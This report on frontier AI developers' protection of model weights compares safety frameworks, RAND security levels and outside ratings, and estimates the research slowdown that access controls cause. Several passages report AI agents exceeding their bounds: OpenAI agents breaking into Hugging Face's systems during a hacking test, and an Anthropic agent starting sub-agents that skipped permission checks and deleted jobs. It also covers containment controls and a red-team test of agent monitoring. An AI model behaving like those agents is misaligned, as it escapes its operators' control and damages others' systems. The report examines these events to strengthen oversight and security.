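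OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It introduced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

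Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also announced changes to its Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way.

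These pauses show that a trigger can change what a developer does. OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delays, and it held back work on its most valuable model. But the new controls were mainly meant to keep OpenAI's models inside their test environments, rather than to prevent theft. Shortly before, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by cutting risky workloads off from the internet and arranging the controls so that a model couldn't get out by compromising just one part. This also makes theft harder, since an intruder on an isolated machine can't easily send a large file anywhere.

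In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as the two routes to severe cyber harm that it had to close. It did not include theft of the weights, although someone who stole them could escape most of the safeguards on both routes.

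OpenAI declared a model Critical before publishing the framework update, which it had expected to finish first. In its three announcements, OpenAI did not say which attacker the enhanced weight protections should stop, or give a RAND level for them. It does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has sections on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse after release, but none on theft.

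OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is more specific about the weights. Its main purpose is to show how OpenAI meets new laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks. According to the newer document, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access and uses approval by several people. It also limits how fast staff can query the weights through an interface, screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts what can leave the environments where models run.

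Approval by several people and limits on outgoing data both belong to RAND's SL3. OpenAI does not mention encrypting the weights while a chip is using them or capping outgoing data in hardware, which are both central to SL4. It calls its list of controls non-exhaustive, so it may have both. The document sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers but has only one list of security controls for all of them, so readers can't tell what OpenAI would add for a model in the highest tier.

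Both OpenAI and Google allow themselves to consider rivals' weaker safeguards when setting their own, but OpenAI's conditions are stricter. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google only has to match its rivals and has not promised to announce when it does this.

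### The other developers compared

Microsoft is unusual in describing protection for models more dangerous than any it had when it wrote its policy. Its February 2025 framework rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. At high risk, Microsoft promises security against most cybercrime groups and insiders. At critical risk, it says it will likely need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, much like the hardware cap in RAND's SL4. It adds that the industry still has to develop the necessary practices.

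METR records that Meta would stop developing a model at its critical level if it could not reduce the risk, and would then restrict the model to a small group of experts. Meta promises to protect such a model against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. It thus openly admits that cost can decide how well it guards its most dangerous model. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. xAI claims to have enough security to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state.

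Anthropic was more explicit than most developers about the attackers it did not expect to stop. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in December 2025, the ASL-3 protections were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

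The pledge quoted earlier came from Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for programming. It does extend protection to state-level actors, but only "eventually". Because the pledge sets no date, Magic could go years without working on that part and still not break its promise.

The table compares these documents. An "implied" RAND level is an estimate based on the attackers or controls that the developer describes.

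| Document and date | Attackers named | RAND level | Trigger | Type of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025, since rewritten) | Criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders | Near SL3, implied | Dangerous capabilities, such as significant help with weapons for people with basic training | Commitment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | External and internal adversaries, no capability given | None | High capability; development halts at Critical until OpenAI specifies controls | Commitment, with the Critical controls left open |
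| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Insiders; others not specified | None | None; one list for all covered models | Description of current practice |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers at SL2+ | SL2+, SL3 and SL4, named | Misuse thresholds, then faster and finally automated AI research | Recommendation |
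| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hackers, no capability given | None | High or critical risk | Commitment, within commercial limits at critical risk |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Most cybercrime groups, insiders | SL3, implied; parts of SL4 at critical risk | High or critical risk | Commitment at high risk, plan at critical risk |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Malicious actors, no capability given | None | Critical capability threshold | Commitment to "appropriate" measures |
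| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Motivated non-state actors | At most SL3, implied | None | Claim about current practice |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy (2024) | Non-state actors, "eventually" states | None | Evidence of dangerous capability | Commitment on non-state actors, undated aim on states |

Developers use their firmest wording for protection against weaker attackers. Anthropic and Microsoft made commitments about criminals and insiders. For protection against states, Google makes only a recommendation, Microsoft describes a likely requirement, and Magic says "eventually". The softer wording is probably honest, and companies that do not know how to stop a foreign intelligence service are right not to promise it. But it also means that no developer in the table would break a firm public commitment by remaining at SL3.

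### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have reached only 52%. The criteria cover everything from identifying risks to running the company, so the totals do not measure weight security in particular.

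Weight security seems to have the same problem. A policy that combined the strongest wording from each column of the table would include Google's RAND levels, OpenAI's provision for halting development and Microsoft's description of bandwidth limits. It would still lack a date for protection against states, because none of the companies gives one.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the framework's move from SL2 to SL2+, especially because the industry increasingly recognises insiders as a serious risk. Earlier versions had recommended SL2 for misuse risks. The reviewer's main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgement. Google may involve outside experts but has not committed to when it will do so, and it does not say who inside the company can block a release. This matters for security because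 the clause about matching other developers would require Google to estimate how well its rivals protect their weights, and they publish very little about it.

A framework's grade reflects only what the company has written. A company that describes less security than it has, perhaps because details would help attackers, would score too low, while one with a well-written policy and careless staff would score too high.

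### Common controls and the missing date

Almost every published framework now covers weight security and includes a similar core of controls. The 2023 White House commitments already included limited access and protection against insiders. Developers have since added more specific measures, such as simulated attacks, approval by several people and restrictions on outgoing data. Google has also raised the level of security it recommends. A single company can make nearly all of these improvements with its own staff, on servers it already uses.

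Controls that depend on new hardware or buildings have hardly spread, even as written promises. Google expects SL4 to involve isolating the weights and improving data centre security, but only for a model that can automate a research team. Microsoft's bandwidth limits are for a risk level that no model had reached when the company wrote its policy. No framework in the table includes a commitment to order secure chips or build a protected site by a given year.

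Astra suggests that developers cannot rely on capability thresholds, instead of a set date, to trigger security work in time. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability only a few days after its evaluations first pointed to a major advance, and it confirmed the classification 25 days later. In that time, a company can isolate workloads, change access rules and encrypt more of its storage, but it cannot design a chip or shield a building. Even the SL5 Task Force, which wants developers to prepare the slow parts years ahead, allows three to six months for the final switch to full protection. A developer whose promise takes effect at the threshold can therefore rely only on protections that already exist or that staff can put in place within weeks.

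A developer has good reasons to avoid a fixed date for SL4 or SL5. Chip makers and cloud providers control much of the schedule, and missing a public deadline invites criticism. But the developer could set dates for the steps it does control. It could promise to give its chip maker a list of security requirements by a certain month, to choose a site for a protected installation by another, and to have outside testers attack a pilot version a year later. It could also begin this work earlier, when it expects a dangerous model within two or three years, instead of waiting for test results from a model it has already trained.

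## How secure the developers are in practice

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably at or slightly below SL3. They could stop most criminal groups, but not a foreign intelligence service that targeted them. No full outside test of either company's defences seems to be public, so this estimate rests on company statements, reviews by people with limited access and the opinions of individual experts. Anthropic's admissions of weakness are the best evidence, because the company can see its own systems and has little reason to understate their security.

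### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's previous model had not required them, but that it expected a coming model might. Anthropic therefore prepared the protections before a test result forced it to, although they were meant only for attackers weaker than a state.

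Anthropic now publishes regular reviews of the dangers its models pose, and the August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on weight security. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic places sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of zero-day exploits. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and a chain combines several, such as one to take over an employee's laptop and another to get from there to a protected server.

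Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop these attackers. Its claim about itself is believable for the reason given above, but its claim about rivals is weaker evidence, since it can't inspect their systems and looks better if nobody else has done more. Faisal notes that Anthropic also said it was investing heavily to reach the higher standard.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders could by itself keep the company short of SL3 in RAND's rating, because SL3 covers insiders who act alone. Whether it does depends on whom Anthropic counts as sophisticated.

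The appendix lists ten controls:

| Control | How it hinders a thief |
|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Copying a very large file takes a long time |
| Approval by two people for access to the weights | One dishonest employee can't reach them alone |
| A list of permitted programs | An intruder's own tools won't start |
| Hardware security keys | A stolen password isn't enough to log in |
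| Device authorisation | Only computers the company knows can connect |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Nobody can easily move files to an outside account |
| Hourly renewal of privileged cloud logins | A hijacked session soon stops working |
| Separated networks | A break-in at one point doesn't open everything else |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Staff have a chance to notice a theft in progress |
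| Location checks on privileged operations | The system rejects commands from unapproved networks |

These defences are sensible against a criminal group. A gang that tricks an engineer into revealing a password still lacks the engineer's hardware key and an approved device. If it takes over the engineer's computer instead, it needs a second person's approval to reach the weights, and then has to send a huge file out through a connection with limited bandwidth while the security team watches for odd behaviour.

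A state has more ways around these obstacles. It might use one unknown flaw to run its code inside a permitted program and another to take control of the system that checks approvals. It could also recruit an administrator who manages several of the controls. A bandwidth limit would still slow the state down, unless that administrator could raise the limit.

Outsiders also can't tell how thoroughly Anthropic applies the ten controls, because the company blacked out its caveats on six of them without indicating which six. A caveat might be trivial, or it might be that a control covers only some of the servers. Anthropic has a good reason for hiding these details, since attackers would read them too.

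Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons given in the same review. The company keeps adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers more places to try. AI models are also improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Finally, Anthropic is making its models harder to misuse through the ordinary service, with stricter checks on customers and measures against distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

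In *Anthropic Risk Report*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for still taking only ASL-3 precautions. His main worry was the theft of "Model 2", whose existence Anthropic disclosed in the August report. He also quoted Anthropic's recommendation that, across the industry, theft of model weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's own protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, so the company doesn't yet appear to meet this standard.

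### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to two people who knew the results of security reviews of both companies. Reuters could not independently verify the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) and *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) give the same rating, but they all retell the Financial Times story and so do not corroborate it.

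Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what it takes to stop a capable state such as China. According to Mehta, Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. RAND's requirements rise most steeply from SL3 to SL4 in these same areas. Rosen also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government, so she does not attribute the whole gap to a lack of effort.

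Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, criticized the companies' effort more harshly. She said that their spending on security did not match their warnings about AI, and that they could do much more and should be required to. Her background makes her a good judge of what a state can do, but her claim about spending is harder to check because neither company's security budget seems to be public.

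Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, the company replied that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because a reviewer without the inside access that RAND wants SL3 testers to have can ask about policies, staff and suppliers, but can't find out whether an alarm goes off when someone starts to copy the weights.

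Outside reviewers could miss controls that Anthropic keeps secret, but they could also fail to notice that a control described on paper doesn't work, so this limitation could make the rating either too low or too high. The main criticism still holds despite Anthropic's reply, because the company had already conceded in August that it could not stop the most capable state attackers. It is still unclear whether Anthropic fully meets SL3.

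There is less evidence on OpenAI, because its frameworks don't specify how capable an attacker it expects to stop. Constantin describes OpenAI as hiring from the CIA, but hiring is an effort to improve security and is little evidence of how secure the company is. OpenAI's rating therefore depends much more than Anthropic's on reviews that outsiders can't read.

Two other estimates are weaker still. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. Thiergart's 2025 remark about weights on researchers' laptops suggests a lower level. It is one expert's judgement and may be out of date, but Thiergart works with AI companies on this problem. If both are right, some developers had most of the protections of SL3 while breaking a basic rule of SL2.

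### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic's critics have also questioned whether it kept the narrower promise it made under ASL-3. The company runs its models partly in data centres that belong to other companies, including Amazon and Google. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concerns the people who work there. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.)

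Anthropic promised protection against corporate spies. The post argues that this promise covers someone at a cloud provider who takes the weights for their employer, because that person would seem to be a corporate spy. The post considers two exceptions in the policy that might exclude them and concludes that neither does.

One question is who counts as an insider. According to the post, the word plainly means Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, and nobody would naturally apply it to the staff of Amazon or Google. The policy gives this reading some support, because it treats suppliers separately from the workforce and requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard even in a partner's data centre with different safeguards.

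The other exception covers state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days. A large cloud company has the resources, but the author argues that it would not have a state's backing and would not need a new attack, presumably because it already controls the building and the machines. Counting Amazon and Google would also make it hard to keep the list to about ten, since other organisations are as skilled at hacking. Several people the author consulted agreed, as did Anthropic's own model, Claude, though a chatbot's reading of a policy is weak evidence even when the policy is its developer's.

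An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat, and pointed to an update from 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3. If the update excludes people at cloud partners, Anthropic did not break its promise, but if it excludes only insiders, the argument about what the word means is still unresolved.

Anthropic's reply is about what it promised, and doesn't show that a technician at a partner's data centre would fail to get the weights. RAND's SL3 also covers partners and suppliers, so on this point it is stricter than Anthropic's policy as the company interprets it. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which may partly explain why reviewers placed it slightly below that level.

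Better contracts with cloud companies would reduce the risk, but a contract can't stop someone who is willing to break it. Confidential computing would reduce the risk more, but it is vulnerable to physical attacks, which is a particular problem here because the provider's staff can get to the servers.

### Why a single level is a rough summary

A rating such as "just below SL3" summarizes dozens of separate facts. Anthropic's list, for example, includes hardware login keys, which RAND requires at SL2, and approval by two people, which belongs to SL3. It also includes a list of permitted software, which is an SL4 measure if strict, although Anthropic's version may be less strict than RAND's. A company can therefore have controls from three levels and still need all the others on RAND's list. RAND warns that avoiding serious gaps is very difficult and takes a comprehensive set of practices.

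Averaging a developer's security levels across areas would be misleading, because a thief can target the weakest one. Suppose a developer meets SL4 in its network connections but only SL2 in its hiring. A criminal group that could not break through the network might get a member hired as a system administrator. If that person can carry a drive containing the weights out of the building, the expensive network hardware won't prevent the theft.

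Weights can still be hard to steal when one control is weak. A poor hiring check on a new administrator matters much less if that person needs a colleague's approval, can't plug in a drive and can send data out only through a capped connection. Security is best judged by the difficulty of the easiest complete route to the weights, counting every obstacle along it. Measuring that difficulty requires testers who try whole routes, and a reviewer with a checklist could easily overestimate or underestimate it.

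Protection can also differ between models at the same company. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's reason was that Sonnet 4 knew noticeably less about biology and chemistry. This is a sensible way to spend a limited security budget, but it means that a security rating for Anthropic describes how the company treats its more dangerous models.

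Incomplete monitoring is another difficulty. The August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Nobody noticed until one of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its later review of AI activity still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

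This incident shows that a company can have a monitoring system that doesn't cover one of the places where monitoring matters most. If a well-informed outsider had asked whether Anthropic monitored its agents, the honest answer would have been yes. Nobody stole any weights, and the agent's actions don't reveal how well Anthropic guards them.

In another, much longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges, without the filters that should block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. The case is only indirectly relevant to theft, because these filters guard against misuse of the model. But weight security relies on the same kind of settings, and a developer could sincerely report that a control was working months after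 it had stopped.

Some outside checks exist. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Such a test reveals far more than a questionnaire, but this one covered the monitoring of agents. A public account of a similar attempt to steal the weights would be more useful for judging a developer's RAND level.

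### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The press accounts of the December reviews give ratings only for OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other leading developers, the public evidence consists mainly of their own policies and of statements about the whole industry, such as Anthropic's view that nobody can stop the most capable attackers.

Google is the hardest case to judge. It designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it can make changes that Anthropic would have to negotiate with a supplier. It also has decades of experience as a target of state hackers. But it is a very large company, and many more people may work near sensitive systems. The levels in Google DeepMind's framework are recommendations rather than measurements of Google's security, so its actual protection could be higher or lower. The estimate of roughly SL3 for frontier companies as a group doesn't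 help much either, because one company can differ a lot from the rest.

xAI's claim that it can stop motivated non-state attackers would, taken at face value, put it at about the same level as the two companies in the December reviews. But it is the company's own favourable description of itself, which makes it weaker evidence than Anthropic's admission of a gap. Meta's framework is less informative still, since it contains no comparable claim.

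For Chinese developers that publish their best models, a RAND level matters only for models they keep private and models they have not yet released, which a thief could get early. Neither the December ratings nor the Western companies' frameworks provide a basis for estimating these developers' levels.

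## How restricted access to weights slows research

Researchers need a model's weights for much of their daily work, so most controls that hinder a thief also hinder them. No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much these controls slow research. Expert opinion suggests that protecting against criminals slows it by a tolerable amount, while isolating research from the internet could slow it a great deal. The slowdown depends heavily on design, because a developer that builds its tools around the controls would lose less time than one that adds the controls later.

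### How researchers use the weights

People who improve a model have to work on the weights themselves, while customers only exchange text with it. During training, the software regularly saves a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Engineers often move checkpoints to other clusters (groups of connected chips) for testing or further training. A 1-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A limit on outbound data that is tight enough to stop a thief also blocks this transfer, so staff have to physically carry the file to the other cluster.

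Training one model at several sites is harder still, because the sites must keep exchanging weight updates. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers one speculative solution for reinforcement learning, in which the sites would work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, for example on medical questions. A researcher loads the weights, trains on some new examples, tests the result, changes the examples or settings, and repeats. A restricted interface can handle this well if the training method is standard. The researcher submits the examples and receives test scores, while the old and new weights stay on the server. But someone who invents a new training method needs new code that reads and changes the weights, and another person has to check that code before it runs.

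Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. They give it text, record the intermediate numbers that its layers produce and look for patterns, then alter some of the numbers to see how the answer changes. These recordings can be larger than the model. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the recordings take up 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens, which is twice the size of a 1-terabyte weight file. Under a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, RAND's example of a cap for individual researchers, someone could take out recordings for only 500 tokens (about 375 words) a month, so the analysis has to run where the weights are stored.

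Delays slow debugging most. When a training run goes wrong, an engineer may open a live session, inspect the numbers, change a line of code and try again within minutes. The SL5 draft prohibits live sessions inside its weight enclaves, so every change must first be tested and signed. If finding a fault takes 20 attempts and each attempt takes two hours longer, the search takes an extra 40 hours. Thousands of expensive chips may sit idle in the meantime.

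### Where each control adds delay

Getting a second person's approval takes little time when a colleague is at the next desk, but much longer at three in the morning. In the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, write a justification and get someone else's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, so a researcher with a long project may have to request it repeatedly. The expiry also prevents an intruder who takes over the account a week later from using the old permission.

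Anthropic also limited outbound data that year, and called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected them to eventually be low enough to make copying the weights unnoticed very difficult, so the first version was presumably looser. To tighten a limit without stopping legitimate work, a company has to know why data leaves its servers, and Anthropic found that introducing the limits forced it to learn this. Much of the effort therefore comes early, while staff trace each flow of data and decide whether they need it.

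A remote interface adds hardly any delay to tasks its designers foresaw. For anything else, the researcher has to ask another team to extend the interface, and at SL4 every change to its code has to wait at least 24 hours. The most original experiments could therefore slow down considerably while routine work continues at nearly full speed. A company that measured only the average delay might miss this difference.

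Compartments divide staff and information into groups so that people in one group can't see another's work. They mainly protect algorithmic insights, but researchers who work on the weights need those insights too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through an imaginary company at each level of security. The request comes from Dr Chen, who helps choose training data and wants to know how another team's very efficient training method depends on that data.

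With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel. At level 2, Dr Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, a researcher with the right clearance writes a summary that leaves out the method and sends it through a monitored channel. This raises an alert because nobody has sent material between these two groups before. Level 4 also requires two people to approve, and adds a hidden mark that identifies Dr Chen's copy. Any document she bases on the summary carries the same restrictions.

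At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in the other group. Her request goes through administrators who may not see technical content, two researchers write the summary together, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media. Besides the delay, she may miss something useful that she hadn't thought to ask about, because the summary covers only her question. Nobody at this level can belong to two of the most sensitive groups at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly difficult for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

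Researchers on an isolated network can't use the internet, online code libraries or outside AI assistants. A developer can run its own assistant inside the network, but it still has to bring in new data and software. Under the SL5 draft, everything from outside waits in a separate staging area while automated systems check it for hidden attacks and people review suspicious items. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and video calls from the secure rooms, so a researcher has to leave the room to discuss a public paper with a colleague at another company.

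### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has come closest to measuring how much restricted access slows research. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists safety goals with target dates and progress updates. By April 2026 the company had begun two "moonshot" security projects, including a mock-up of a highly secure research environment. In May it postponed the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into ordinary security improvements across the company. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

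Anthropic did not explain this doubt, so lost productivity may be only one reason for it. Whatever the reason, the timing is a problem because Anthropic says in the same roadmap that its models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, with full automation among the possibilities. A foreign state would have more reason to steal such a model than any earlier one, and the isolated network might not be ready until a year or more after the model.

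On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. Most of the effort had gone into test environments, where it ran workloads to find out how much these practices would reduce productivity. It had also studied the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it needed and begun to introduce them in its real systems. It plans to move some inference, the running of trained models to produce answers, into isolated environments soon.

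The update gives no figure for lost productivity. Anthropic may have one internally, since it shares an unredacted version of the roadmap with all full-time employees. That figure would probably understate how much full isolation slows work. Anthropic did not focus on matching physical security, and a test without it would miss much of the time staff lose to guarded doors, escorts and leaving the room to make phone calls.

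OpenAI has restricted who can know about a project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the model only with colleagues who also had access. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* mentions isolated computers for proprietary technology and restrictions on talking about projects in shared spaces.

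Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. This is the closest there is to a public account from the researchers themselves, but it is a newspaper's summary and includes no estimate of how much time they lost. OpenAI still finished and released o1, a major advance, under the restrictions, though it is unknown whether it would have finished sooner without them. The company also paused some work on Astra in August 2026 to install controls, but that pause doesn't show how much the controls slow everyday work.

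### Expert opinion and the number of people affected

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of protection for insights to be a minimal burden. They think that level 3 would noticeably constrain work but is within the range of what defence contractors already manage, while levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation operates. The experts they consulted argued strongly about measures that harm productivity. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and that it would reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the loss.

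Only one of the participants had expertise in AI research, so these opinions about lost productivity come mostly from people who protect research. They are also about protecting insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that protecting only the weights should disrupt daily work less.

Evidence from other secretive fields is mixed. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the extreme compartments typical of secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Her opinion deserves some weight because she wants developers to be able to reach SL5 and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the more hopeful example of quantitative trading firms. An employee could give away such a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation,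 yet the firms keep their secrets and remain profitable. This shows that a company can do well under strict secrecy, but not how much faster it would work without it. These firms also usually protect their secrets from competitors rather than intelligence agencies.

The size of the disruption also depends on how many people have access now. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company worked with model weights in their daily research. RAND's SL3 would let about 100 people run their own code next to the weights and 50 work on them in an isolated room. If Dean's assumption is right, more than 800 people would have to switch to restricted interfaces. Dean expected that throughout 2025 companies would gain more from broad access than from better security.

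But cutting access would make the weights much more secure. ASL-3 doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Moving researchers to a restricted interface would therefore reduce the number of people Anthropic has to trust.

### When a slowdown pays for itself

Even without a measured figure, we can work out how effective the controls would have to be. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that might steal its weights, roughly the lead over Chinese developers that Dean assumed. If the developer accepts controls that slow its research by 10%, it makes only 10.8 months of progress in a year, a loss of 1.2 months. A theft would erase the entire six-month lead.

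If the controls cut the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points, they save an average of 0.6 months a year, half of what they cost. They break even at 20 points, because 20% of six months is 1.2 months. In general:

required cut in the yearly chance of theft = (12 × slowdown) ÷ (lead in months × share of the lead that a theft erases)

The table gives the required cut in percentage points if a theft erases the whole lead.

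| Slowdown | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 20 |

A developer with a short lead has little to protect, so controls are worthwhile only if they barely slow research or greatly reduce the risk of theft. If the yearly chance of theft is only 15%, even perfect protection can't cut it by 20 points, so a 10% slowdown isn't worthwhile under these assumptions. The required cut also grows if a theft does less damage. A thief without enough chips might gain only half the lead, which would double the required cut to 40 points.

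The simple sum slightly overstates how much controls must reduce the risk of theft to be worthwhile, because a developer that has already lost 1.2 months of its lead to them has only 4.8 months left for a thief to erase. The error is small when the risk is low and grows as the risk rises. If the yearly chance of theft starts at 50%, a developer without controls keeps an average of three months of its lead. With controls, it keeps the same average if the risk falls to 37.5%, so a cut of 12.5 percentage points is enough to break even.

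Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness also uses a 10% slowdown, but as an illustration. He argues that the United States would clearly do better to work at 90% of its current speed and keep its lead than to lose the whole lead to theft. This is true if theft is nearly certain without the controls and the controls nearly always prevent it. If theft is less likely, or if a state can often defeat the controls, whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on the numbers in the table.

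A slowdown of about 10% could come from delays in a fairly small part of the work. If researchers spend a fifth of their time on tasks that involve the weights, and access controls make those tasks take 50% longer, the same research takes 10% more time and progress per year falls by about 9%. The loss would be smaller if the company spends much of its time waiting for training runs, since researchers can deal with approvals during the runs.

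The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It measures a theft only in lost months. If criminals used a stolen model to build a weapon, the harm to the public could far exceed any commercial loss, and the controls would be worth having at a much smaller cut in risk.
- A slowdown helps every competitor, while a theft may help only the thief. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's related argument that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not.
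- A thief might get the algorithmic insights by another route and catch up anyway, in which case protecting the weights saves less of the lead.
- The same controls also make it harder to sabotage a model or for a misbehaving AI model to copy itself out of the company. The sum gives them no credit for this.
- The slowdown continues every year. After five years at 10%, the developer has lost six months, as much as the theft would have cost it.

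Nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, has a good estimate of the yearly chance that weights will be stolen. A company can measure delays to its research much more easily than the risk it has avoided, so managers may overemphasize the delays. Burdensome safeguards can also distort how a company assesses its models. According to GovAI, Anthropic said its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

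### How design can lower the cost

Many of the delays come from applying new controls to tools built for open access. The 2 terabytes of recordings in the interpretability example are a problem only if they have to leave the secure zone. A researcher could store and analyse them there, as the SL5 draft recommends, and export a chart of a few kilobytes. The zone needs enough chips and storage for this, and someone has to write the analysis tools in advance, but it can make it much easier to work under a low cap on outbound data.

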